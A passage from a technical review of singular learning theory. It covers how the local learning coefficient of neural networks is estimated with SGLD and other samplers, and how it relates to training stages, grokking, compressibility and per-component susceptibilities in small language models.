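Multiplying by $\tfrac12t\mu_i$ and adding up the directions gives

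$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{tr^2\mu_i}{1+tr^2\mu_i}.$$

Each fraction is close to 1 if $\mu_i$ is far above $1/(tr^2)$, and close to 0 if it is far below. The estimate is half of a soft count of the directions that the loss constrains more tightly than the Gaussian does. For a loss with eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0.01, it comes out as follows:

| $tr^2$ | Fraction for $\mu=100$ | Fraction for $\mu=1$ | Fraction for $\mu=0.01$ | Estimate |
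|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.010 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 1.245 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 1.495 |

All three eigenvalues are positive, so the true LLC is 1.5. At $tr^2=1$ the estimate is only half of that.

The spectra that Meterez and colleagues measured in language models have no wide gap between large eigenvalues and zero. If they did, the choice of $t$ and $r$ would hardly matter as long as the threshold fell in the gap. If the power-law tail of their Gauss–Newton eigenvalues continued, a tenfold increase in $t$ would multiply the count by about eleven. An estimate for a language model then depends heavily on where $t$ and $r$ place the threshold, so two estimates are comparable only if they use the same settings.

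### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

The estimator of Lau and colleagues puts the localised posterior into Watanabe's formula:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big[\langle L_n\rangle-L_n(\theta^*)\big].$$

To compute the average, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It is gradient descent on small batches with random noise added at every step:

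1. Compute $L_n(\theta^*)$ and start the chain at $\theta=\theta^*$.
2. Draw a batch of examples and compute its average loss $L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)$ and the gradient.
3. Record the batch loss, which comes free with the gradient.
4. Draw a vector $z$ of independent standard normal numbers and update the weights with step size $\eta$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\frac\eta2\Big[n\beta\,\nabla L_{\text{batch}}(\theta)+\gamma(\theta-\theta^*)\Big]+\sqrt\eta\,z.$$

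5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract $L_n(\theta^*)$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

For networks with about 100 million weights, Lau and colleagues used a million training examples, batches of 500, $\gamma=1$, a step size of $2\times10^{-8}$ and 50,000 steps, of which they kept the last 10%. For networks with about a thousand weights, they used a step size of $5\times10^{-7}$ and 10,000 steps.

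The step size matters most, and a quadratic loss shows why. The gradient part of the update is gradient descent on $L$ with a step size of $\eta t/2$, so the stability limit on the curvature is $4/(\eta t)$. With the settings for the largest networks, that is about 2,800. If any direction is steeper, the chain diverges, and its losses overflow to "not a number" (NaN). Below the limit, the finite steps make the weights spread too far, and a direction contributes

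$$\frac12\cdot\frac1{1-\eta t\mu/4}$$

to the estimate instead of one half. A direction at half the limit therefore counts double.

Flat directions cause the opposite error. The chain starts with no spread at all and needs about $1/(\eta t\mu)$ steps to approach its final spread. With the same settings, this takes about 700 steps for a curvature of 1 and 69,000 for a curvature of 0.01. The second number is more than the whole run, so a direction that flat reaches only about half its final variance and contributes about half of what it should. Along a direction with no curvature, 50,000 steps spread the weights by about 0.03, although the Gaussian with $\gamma=1$ would allow a spread of 1. In such a run, the length of the chain restricts the samples far more than the Gaussian does. (These figures ignore the noise in the batch gradients.)

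Lau and colleagues recommend running the chain until the recorded loss is completely flat, since even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate. To detect steps that are too large, they borrow a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which accepts or rejects each proposed step so that the errors from finite steps cancel out. They compute the acceptance probability but accept every step anyway, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. (Their appendix advises a larger step size when acceptance is too low, which is the wrong way round.)

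Estimates can also come out negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. This happens when the chain finds weights with a lower loss than the ones it started from. Suppose training stopped while the loss still had a slope $g$ along a direction of curvature $\mu$. That direction then contributes

$$\frac12-\frac{tg^2}{2\mu},$$

which is negative if $g$ exceeds $\sqrt{\mu/t}$. For $\mu=1$ and $t=72{,}000$, a slope of 0.004 is enough. Raising $\gamma$ holds the chain back, but if $\gamma$ is too large the samples reflect the Gaussian and not the loss. Lau and colleagues suggest keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10, and using smaller steps and a longer chain instead.

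There is also a theoretical gap, because the definition of the LLC uses a small ball with a sharp edge, while the Gaussian extends to every weight setting. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the two agree under some condition on $\gamma$, which they leave open. The loss $u^2v^4$ shows that a condition is necessary. Near $(0,1)$ it behaves like $u^2$, so the LLC there is 1/2. But a Gaussian with $\gamma=1$ around that point also covers the line $v=0$, where the loss rises only as $v^4$. As $t$ grows, the posterior moves towards that line, and the average gives 1/4.

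### Tests against known answers

The largest networks with a known learning coefficient are deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the minima of deep linear networks are highly degenerate. The smallest example is $y=uvx$. If the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to $u^2v^2$. In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the global minima of a deep linear network.

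Lau and colleagues generated 54 to 100 random networks in each of six size classes, from about a thousand to 100 million weights. The estimates followed the formula closely across the whole range, both at the weights that had generated the data and at minima that SGD had found, although the SGD case used the same data for training and measuring. Some chains diverged and gave no result. The LLC at a randomly chosen minimum can also be higher than the lowest LLC among the minima, so the formula gives only a lower bound on the correct value.

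Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, tested whether small batches distort the estimate. They used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and between 100 and 100,000 training examples. SGLD with batches of 32 agreed almost exactly with MALA, which uses the whole dataset at every step, and took far less computation when the dataset was large. Because both methods used the same step size, their agreement is evidence that small batches caused little distortion, but not that either chain ran long enough. Furman and Lau also report that the estimate is robust to rescaling ReLU units if each weight has a suitable step size. Using a single step size for all weights would remove this robustness, because rescaling changes the curvatures.

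For ordinary networks, the true LLC is unknown, so estimates can only be compared with each other. When Lau and colleagues trained an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a higher learning rate, a smaller batch and more momentum each lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. The estimates differed between runs even though nearly all the runs reached zero training loss. But a higher learning rate and a smaller batch also lower the maximum curvature at which training is stable, and lower curvature leaves fewer directions above the threshold in the soft count. The chains had at most 3,000 steps, too few for directions with a curvature much below 0.4 to reach their full spread. The lower estimates may therefore partly reflect the familiar drop in sharpness rather than more degenerate minima.

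### Comparing samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, built a benchmark from deep linear networks at points whose exact LLC they can compute. "Special" points are the most degenerate minima, where Aoyagi's formula applies exactly. "Generic" points can be any minimum, but computing their LLC requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which is feasible only up to about 10,000 weights.

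They tested plain SGLD, two versions of it that adapt each weight's step size (as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do), and two samplers that use momentum, SGHMC and SGNHT. Every sampler brought the average error close to zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD on special points, a substantial share of the chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less. They were also better at ranking networks by LLC, which is what most applications need. Their advantage was clear at ten million weights, smaller at 100 million and doubtful at 100,000.

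The quadratic calculation suggests a reason. With one step size for all weights, the steepest directions contribute too much to the estimate, while the samples have not yet spread out along the flattest ones. RMSProp takes smaller steps along steep directions and larger steps along flat ones, which reduces both errors.

No sampler was best everywhere. On the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at generic points but underestimated the coefficient at special ones. The adaptive samplers consistently overestimated it at generic points, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain, and the momentum samplers did best overall. Hitchcock and Hoogland nonetheless recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are obvious. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump to many times $d/2$, the maximum possible value, whereas the Adam version's estimates get worse gradually.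 On single attention heads of a small four-layer language model, the RMSProp version gave consistent curves over training and plain SGLD did not. This is evidence that the RMSProp version is stable, but its accuracy there could not be checked because the true values are unknown.

No existing theorem guarantees that these samplers work. The standard proofs for SGLD assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$ in the weights, which breaks this assumption for two layers or more. For the loss $w^4$, the gradient part of an SGLD step multiplies $w$ by $1-2\eta tw^2$. Once $w^2$ exceeds $1/(\eta t)$, this moves the weight further from the minimum at every step. A chain that starts at the minimum may not get that far in any practical run, but nobody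 has turned this into a guarantee. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it a central open question what limits how far a chain effectively explores.

Deep linear networks also lack some kinds of degeneracy. Their LLC is always half the number of directions that lead away from the set of minima. The loss $w^4$ has one such direction but an LLC of 1/4, so the benchmark contains no losses of this kind. Accuracy on deep linear networks is therefore only indirect evidence of accuracy on language models.

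### Measuring the volume directly

The LLC is an exponent in the volume law and doesn't include the constant $c$. Halving every Hessian eigenvalue of a regular loss with a million weights multiplies the low-loss volume by about $10^{150{,}000}$ but leaves the LLC at 500,000. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself at a fixed tolerance, mostly on the KL divergence from the original network's predictions. Their region contains all the weight settings reachable from the trained network in a straight line without exceeding that tolerance.

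Let $\rho(u)$ be the distance from the trained weights to the edge of the region in direction $u$, and let $A_d$ be the surface area of a sphere of radius one in $d$ dimensions. The volume is then

$$V=\frac{A_d}{d}\;\mathbb{E}_u\big[\rho(u)^d\big].$$

The simplest way to estimate the volume is to draw random directions, find the distance $\rho$ to the edge along each one, and average $\rho^d$. This estimate is correct on average but almost always far too low. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and the edge is at distance 1 in most directions but at 1.1 in one direction out of ten million. Because $1.1^{1000}$ is about $10^{41}$, the rare directions contain nearly all the volume, and no practical sample would include one. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simple estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small.

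To fix this, they draw flat directions more often and correct for the resulting bias. They multiply each random direction by a matrix $P$ of determinant one, which stretches it along the flat directions, and divide $\rho^d$ by the $d$-th power of the stretched vector's length. For a quadratic cost, the ideal $P$ is proportional to $H^{-1/2}$, and a single direction then gives the exact volume. For large networks, they take $P$ from Adam's running estimates of the squared gradients. The estimate is never negative and is right on average, so the chance that it exceeds the true volume a thousandfold is at most one in a thousand. When two choices of $P$ give different estimates, the larger estimate is therefore nearly always the better one.

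Many regions have infinite volume because some weights have no effect on the network's outputs on the data. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight the volume by the distribution of initial weights, which gives the probability of drawing an equivalent network at random. For Pythia-31M, a language model with 31 million weights, and a tolerance of 0.01 in KL divergence, they estimate this probability at one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that fp32 uses to store one. Either the estimate is still far below the true volume, or the trained weights lie far out in the tails of the initial distribution.

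Scherlis and Belrose's method needs only a few sampled directions, whereas SGLD needs thousands of steps to converge. But unlike the LLC, their volume depends on the choice of coordinates, because rescaling the weights changes any volume measured at a fixed tolerance. Their method also measures along straight lines, so it misses parts of a curved valley. For example, the zero-loss valley $w_1w_2=1$ bends away on both sides of $(1,1)$, so the measured region ends after a short distance even though the valley continues. In their experiments, networks that had overfitted and generalised badly had smaller volumes, and the volume around a language model shrank during training.

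## Changes in the learning coefficient during training

LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings, so researchers often keep the settings fixed and compare estimates across checkpoints. A formula from Bayesian statistics can guide what they look for, but it describes how the posterior changes with more data, not how a network changes with more training.

### Trading fit against complexity

Divide parameter space into regions, each with its own best setting $\theta^*$. The posterior probability of a region $W$ is proportional to

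$$Z_n(W)=\int_W e^{-nL_n(\theta)}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The region's free energy is $F_n(W)=-\log Z_n(W)$, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. Watanabe's formula gives its value for large $n$:

$$F_n(W)=nL_n(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

The first two terms follow from the volume law. With a flat prior, $m=1$ and a volume of $cK^\lambda$ below excess loss $K$,

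$$Z_n\approx e^{-nL(\theta^*)}\int_0^\infty e^{-nK}\,c\lambda K^{\lambda-1}\,dK=e^{-nL(\theta^*)}\,c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,n^{-\lambda}.$$

The negative logarithm of a region's probability is $nL(\theta^*)+\lambda\log n$ plus a constant. A region can therefore have high probability because its best loss is low or because it contains many nearly equivalent parameter settings.

The fit term grows faster than the complexity term, so lower loss matters more as data accumulate. Suppose region B has a loss 0.001 lower than region A and an LLC higher by 10. B becomes more probable than A once $0.001\,n>10\log n$, which happens at about 117,000 examples. The switch is abrupt, since A is about a hundred times as probable as B 5,000 examples earlier, and the odds are reversed 5,000 examples later.

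This calculation ignores the constant term, which includes the constant $c$ from the volume law and can be very large. In the earlier million-weight example, halving the Hessian's eigenvalues changes this term by about 347,000. With a loss gap of 0.001, offsetting that change would take about 350 million examples. The formula shows which way the balance shifts as $n$ grows, but the LLC and the loss alone rarely determine the value of $n$ at which a real network would cross over.

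*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning, with regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) in place of loss. It likewise predicts that agents learn simple policies with high regret before complex ones with low regret.

### Polygons in a toy model

A Bayesian phase transition is a switch of this kind as $n$ increases. Each sample size has its own posterior, so no network has to move between regions. A training run usually has a fixed dataset and occupies one point at a time, so it can change regions only if the optimiser finds a path between them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) call this second kind of change a dynamical transition, and they studied both kinds in the same small network in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

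The network $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$ compresses six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Each column of $W$ is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. Chen and colleagues proved that the loss has critical points (points of zero gradient) where the arrows form regular polygons, so they knew the candidate stages before training any networks.

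The hexagon represents all six inputs. The network has 18 weights, and rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the LLC is $17/2=8.5$. The pentagon ignores one input, which leaves two entries of $W$ and one bias free to vary and lowers the LLC to 7. Its loss is 0.0687, compared with 0.0482 for the hexagon.

Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when they sampled it, the switch came between 600 and 700. This good agreement depends on more than the LLC. The two leading terms alone would put the switch near 450 examples, or near 1,000 if the squared error is halved, as in the paper's likelihood.

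They then trained the network by SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a high-loss square so that training would pass through several stages. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known polygons, and each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC. Some estimates were negative, so only their order is informative. The runs that progressed furthest went from squares to a pentagon and then to a pentagon with one positive bias. None reached the hexagon, although the posterior favours it at that sample size. The final pentagon has the same LLC as the hexagon but a higher loss, so the leading terms favour the hexagon at every sample size.

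Chen and colleagues propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves between two regions, the posterior also switches between them at some sample size. But the posterior can switch between two regions without training doing so, as the missing hexagon illustrates. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw in training and was inconclusive for those two.

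### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The formula may not apply to training, because gradient descent does not sample from the posterior. A run follows a single path, may never cross a loss barrier, and depends on the learning rate and batch size. The number of training steps is also not a sample size.

In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues reply that SGD with a constant step size often behaves approximately like Langevin dynamics, and so like sampling from a tempered posterior. They cite a 2017 analysis by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei. Chen and colleagues instead rely on a general principle of nonlinear dynamics, that the critical points of a potential shape the paths of systems moving through it.

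These replies give reason to expect that the LLC is related to training, and the entropic force that Di Carlo and colleagues measured is an example of noise moving weights towards roomier regions. But the sampling approximation is most plausible inside a region the run has had time to explore, whereas the free-energy formula compares regions the run may never move between. Cullen and colleagues use the formula only to identify which region is statistically preferred. They treat the timing of the move as dependent on the optimiser and acknowledge that a full theory connecting the two is missing.

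### Stages in small transformers

Nobody can list the critical points of larger networks in advance, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, started from the LLC curve. They smoothed it, marked the plateaus where its slope was close to zero, and treated the periods between plateaus as developmental stages. They looked for changes in what the network did and how its components worked only after defining these stages.

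They studied a language model with two attention layers, no MLP layers and about three million weights. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context linear regression. In this task, each sequence contains pairs $(x,y)$ from a new linear rule, and the network has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs to predict the next $y$.

| Stage | Training steps | Change found |
|---|---|---|
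| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions come to match the frequencies of token pairs |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Model learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and positions start to matter |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form, and the LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model learns from context |
| LM5 | after 17,000 | None |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Regression model learns the best prediction that ignores context |
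| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Model learns to use the earlier pairs |
| LR3, LR4 | 40,000–126,000 and 126,000–320,000 | Model gets worse on unusually large inputs, many normalisation weights go to zero, and the LLC falls |
| LR5 | after 320,000 | None |

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the head raises the probability of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. Induction heads rely on a previous-token head in the first layer, which records at each position which token came before.

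Hoogland and colleagues knew to look for induction heads, which researchers had already described in such models, but they set the stage boundaries using the learning coefficient curve. Other random seeds gave similar boundaries. In the regression model, Hessian statistics did not clearly show the boundaries.

Because the stages are broad and there are many possible measurements, a search is likely to find some change in most stages, wherever the boundaries lie. A stronger test would fix the measurements first and compare the LLC boundaries with randomly placed ones. Some changes also start before the stage they are assigned to. For example, the heads of the induction circuit began to interact in LM2. The paper's title says that degeneracy "drives" development, but its discussion leaves causation to future work.

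The falls in the LLC do not fit the simple account in which a model's complexity only grows during training. For the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the collapse of the normalisation weights partly explains the falls, because it makes the output insensitive to many other weights. A fall in the LLC at constant loss lowers the free energy, but they do not fully explain why or when such falls happen.

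### Coefficients for single attention heads

An LLC for the whole network does not show which component has changed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) defines two narrower versions. The weight-refined LLC varies only one component's weights $v$ and keeps the others fixed at $u^*$. The data-refined LLC measures the loss $L'$ on a chosen type of data. With both refinements, the coefficient is still the exponent in the volume law, but $V(\epsilon)$ is now the volume of nearby settings of $v$ for which $L'(u^*,v)$ is within $\epsilon$ of its value at the trained point. To estimate this coefficient, the sampler updates only the component's weights and takes its batches from the chosen data.

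The learning coefficients of a model's parts need not add up to the coefficient of the whole model. For the loss $(u+v)^2$, each weight alone has a coefficient of 1/2, and the two together also have a coefficient of 1/2. For $u^2v^2$ at the origin, each weight alone has a coefficient of zero, because fixing the other at zero makes the loss zero everywhere, but the two together have a coefficient of 1/2.

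Wang and colleagues tracked the learning coefficient of every attention head over training in the same kind of two-layer language model. A clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, and the groups matched the functions that the researchers had separately assigned to the heads from attention patterns and ablations. The types were previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and a remaining group that they called multigram heads, which help predict common token sequences, including ones with gaps.

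In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets, ended with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many sequences. This fits interpreting the coefficient as a description length. The coefficient's values throughout training also mattered, since Wang and colleagues say they could not have confidently grouped the heads from the final values alone.

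Wang and colleagues changed the data used to measure the coefficient, which gave them a hypothesis they could test. Two induction heads had almost the same coefficient on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient on computer code. When they ablated that head, the model predictions that suffered most tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

They also used the curves to infer a previously undescribed dependence between heads. They measured the coefficients on text containing only simple sequences, generated by a one-layer model. The coefficients of the first-layer multigram heads started to fall in LM3, so they hypothesised that these heads were beginning to support those in the second layer. Ablations with nested brackets then showed such a dependence emerging at about the expected time.

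### A general solution that fades

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) applied the free-energy tradeoff to a change that earlier work had found. They trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million weights on sequences of 16 pairs, drawing the linear rule for each sequence from a fixed list of $M$ rules.

Two methods solve this task well. Ridge regression fits a rule to the pairs seen so far, with a penalty on large coefficients, and works for rules outside the list. The other method averages the $M$ listed rules, weighted by how well each fits the pairs. It is more accurate on the training distribution, but the network has to store the list.

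With very few rules, the network learned to use the memorised list directly. With 362 or more, it learned ridge regression and kept using it. Between 16 and 128 rules, the network first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it, so its loss on new rules fell and later rose.

Carroll and colleagues explain this by arguing that a longer list makes the memorising solution more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the switch should come later. As expected, the loss gap shrank as $M$ grew. The estimated LLC of the memorising solution rose and passed that of ridge regression at about the $M$ where the temporary phase first appeared. Unexpectedly, this estimate levelled off above 32 rules, perhaps because the networks only partly implemented the memorising solution.

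All the LLC estimates come from fully trained networks. The value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on far more rules, which have a different loss surface. The study therefore compares the likely complexity of the two solutions but doesn't measure it in one network before and after the switch. The Bayesian account implies that the other solution should always replace ridge regression eventually, but above the threshold it never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause could be insufficient training, limited capacity or a real difference between training and Bayesian inference, but they cannot say which.

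### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs well on new data only much later, often suddenly. The standard example is addition modulo a prime $p$, where the network is trained on part of the addition table and has to fill in the rest. The training loss is close to zero both before and after this improvement, so the difference in free energy between the two solutions is roughly the difference in their LLCs multiplied by $\log n$. The solution with the lower LLC is therefore favoured without a trade-off with fit.

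Cullen and colleagues trained networks with 1,024 hidden units and the activation $x^2$ on addition modulo 53. Accuracy on held-out sums showed when grokking happened, independently of the LLC. The estimated LLC, averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as held-out accuracy climbed, even though the estimates used only training data.

The trace of the Hessian rose and fell along with the LLC during this period. A drop in curvature can lower the LLC estimate at fixed sampler settings, so the joint fall does not establish that degeneracy changed. The later behaviour is more informative because, once accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling to a plateau while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues attribute this to weight decay simplifying the network while the directions still in use become sharper.

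They also derive formulas for the LLC in these networks. Each hidden unit has $3p$ weights, and one combination of them is free because scaling the incoming weights by $\alpha$ and the outgoing ones by $1/\alpha^2$ changes nothing. For $K$ hidden units, a typical solution with learned features therefore has

$$\lambda=\tfrac12K(3p-1).$$

In their experiments, the final estimates did grow linearly with both $p$ and $K$. For the early memorising solution, their upper bound is $\tfrac12pK$. With $p=53$ and $K=1{,}024$, that is 27,136, compared with 80,896 for the generalising solution, whereas their account of grokking requires the memorising solution to have the higher LLC. The two values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, and a solution that effectively uses fewer hidden units would have a lower LLC. The evidence that the LLC falls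 during grokking comes from the measured curves, not these formulas.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict how long grokking takes, using the idea from chemistry that reaction rates depend exponentially on an energy. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the grokking time fell as the paper's measure of free-energy change rose, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada counts this as consistent with the hypothesis, although the formula as printed predicts that the logarithm should rise. In chemistry, the relevant energy is the barrier between two states rather than the difference between them, and the study did not measure barriers.

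Lakkapragada repeated the test with 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, this time inferring the transitions from drops in the loss curve. The line sloped upwards with one method of detecting drops and downwards with a simpler one, so he called the result inconclusive.

The same study found LLC estimates for polynomial models well below the theoretical value. A likely reason is that high powers barely affect the loss on the restricted range of inputs. At $x=0.5$, $x^{100}$ is about $10^{-30}$, so the loss has far too little curvature along that term's coefficient for the sampler to detect. Lakkapragada instead suggests that different polynomials can agree on a restricted range, but two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval.

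Researchers still disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes one account that instead compares grokking to the slow relaxation of a glass.

### Compressibility

If the LLC measures how precise a network's weights have to be, a network with a lower LLC should tolerate coarser rounding. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

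Their theory concerns a message in two parts, a description of the model followed by the data encoded with that model's predictions. They prove that some code of this kind exceeds the ideal length by

$$R_n=\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1),$$

provided that the model can represent the true distribution and never gives any outcome a probability close to zero. These are the complexity terms of the free energy. In the crossing example, region B costs 117 nats (168 bits) more to describe at 117,000 examples, and its lower loss saves the same amount on the data.

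For rounding, they give a looser argument. A grid with spacing $h$ in $d$ dimensions has cells of volume $h^d$. If a cell must fit inside the region with excess loss below $\epsilon$, whose volume scales as $\epsilon^\lambda$, then $h$ can be at most about $\epsilon^{\lambda/d}$. Each weight therefore needs about

$$b=\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\epsilon$$

bits. In the experiment, Urdshals and colleagues rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Across a large range of checkpoints, this number rose in a straight line with the estimated LLC, with $R^2=0.98$ for the models they highlight. They did not use the curve to identify stages, and they left some checkpoints out of the fits.

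The result is useful because nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, and rounding provides a check without sampling. But both quantities rose during training, and any two steadily rising quantities correlate strongly. Comparing different models at the same loss and training step would be a harder test. The formula is also meant for very small $\epsilon$, and at $\epsilon=0.5$ it gives at most half a bit per weight, too little to store even a sign. It makes the number of bits linear in the LLC, whereas the paper describes the linear relationship sometimes in bits and sometimes in the number of allowed values.

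Rounding and LLC sampling both measure how much the loss rises when the weights move a finite distance. Their agreement is good evidence that LLC estimates track a large model's sensitivity to such moves, but much weaker evidence that the estimates equal the exponent in Watanabe's theory. Urdshals and colleagues expect the estimated and true values to differ.

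## How network components respond to small changes in the data

Measuring the learning coefficients of two induction heads on computer code revealed a difference between the heads that did not appear on ordinary text. A susceptibility measures the effect of a much smaller change in the data, such as adding slightly more code or weighting one token slightly more. A simulated magnet shows how such small responses can reveal hidden structure.

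### Finding a wall in a magnet

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The energy $E$ is lower when neighbouring spins agree, but heat flips spins at random. Each arrangement has a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, so the inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly neighbours align.

Elliott and Murfet simulated a 20-by-20 grid of spins. Region A fills the left half. In the right half, a row of missing spins forms a wall between region B above and region C below. They drew 20,000 arrangements of the spins at $\beta=0.44$ and computed how each of six probe spins covaries with the total spin of each region.

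| Position of the probe spin | Covariance with A | Covariance with B | Covariance with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper half | 25–41 | 15 | 3 |
| A, lower half | 25–41 | 4 | 13 |
| B | 11–16 | 25–41 | 0–1 |
| C | 11–16 | 0–1 | 25–41 |

Each probe varies most strongly with its own region. The wall shows up as near-zero values between B and C, and the values for the two A probes show which half of A each is in. Someone with only this table could work out most of the layout.

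The result depends on the temperature. In a similar experiment with a single gap in the wall, a probe's covariance with its own side was more than 25 times its covariance with the other side at $\beta\approx0.35$. Near $\beta=0.44$, spins covary over such long distances that the ratio fell to about one. (Opposite edges of that grid were neighbours, so the two sides also touched away from the wall, and the ratio partly reflects the probe's distance from that second border.)

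### From a derivative to a covariance

Let $q$ be the training distribution and $q'$ another distribution, such as computer code. Mixing in a share $h$ of the new data gives

$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q',\qquad L^h=L+h\,\Delta L,\qquad \Delta L=L_{q'}-L,$$

where $L_{q'}$ is the loss on the new data. With $t=n\beta$, the average of an observable $\phi$ under the tempered posterior is

$$\langle\phi\rangle_h=\frac{\int\phi\,e^{-tL^h}\pi\,d\theta}{\int e^{-tL^h}\pi\,d\theta}.$$

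The susceptibility $\chi$ is the derivative of this average with respect to $h$, taken at $h=0$ and divided by $t$. Differentiating the numerator multiplies the integrand by $-t\,\Delta L$ and contributes $-t\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle$. Differentiating the denominator contributes $+t\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle$. Adding the two and dividing by $t$ gives

$$\chi=-\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle-\langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big)=-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\Delta L].$$

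Physicists call this the fluctuation–dissipation theorem. It makes susceptibilities practical to compute, because samples from the original posterior are enough to estimate the response to any number of data changes.

The identity is easy to check for a loss with one weight. Let $L=\tfrac12\mu w^2$, and suppose the new data add a constant slope, $\Delta L=gw$. The minimum moves to $-hg/\mu$, and the average weight moves with it, so the susceptibility of $w$ is $-g/(t\mu)$. The covariance gives the same answer, since $w$ has variance $1/(t\mu)$ in the original posterior. For the same slope, a weight with curvature 0.01 moves 10,000 times as far as one with curvature 100.

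The theorem describes how the posterior shifts, and a network retrained on the new mixture may change differently.

### One component and one token at a time

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied this to the parts of a language model. They split the weights into those of a component $C$, written $v$, and all the others, written $u$, and chose the observable

$$\phi_C(w)=\delta(u-u^*)\,\big[L(w)-L(w^*)\big].$$

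The delta function holds the other weights at their trained values $u^*$, so $\phi_C$ is the excess loss when only the component's weights change. The component's learning coefficient is $t$ times the average of $\phi_C$, up to a normalising factor.

The change in the data can be as small as giving extra weight to one token $y$ after one context $x$. With $\ell_{xy}$ for the loss on that token, the per-token susceptibility is

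$$\chi^C_{xy}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C,\;\ell_{xy}-L\big].$$

The average of these values over tokens drawn from $q'$ is the susceptibility to $q'$, and their average over the training distribution is zero. The response matrix has one row per token and one column per component, so tokens replace the probe spins and components replace the regions.

Estimating an entry takes two SGLD chains, one that moves only the component's weights and one that moves all the weights. Let $k$ be the excess loss $L_n-L_n(w^*)$ and let $f_{xy}=\ell_{xy}-L_n$. The estimate is

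$$\hat\chi^C_{xy}=-\,\overline{k\,f_{xy}}^{\,C}+\overline{k}^{\,C}\;\overline{f_{xy}}^{\,\text{all}},$$

where the bars are averages over the component's chain or the chain for all weights. The formula omits a constant factor that differs between components. Researchers remove its effect by rescaling each column of the matrix to the same variance.

Baker and colleagues used $t=30$, a localising strength of $\gamma=300$ and a step size of 0.001. In directions with curvature well below $\gamma/t=10$, the Gaussian therefore restricts the weights more than the loss does. Elliott and Murfet cite a proof that the estimates converge to the population values as $t$ grows without limit, but 30 is not obviously large enough.

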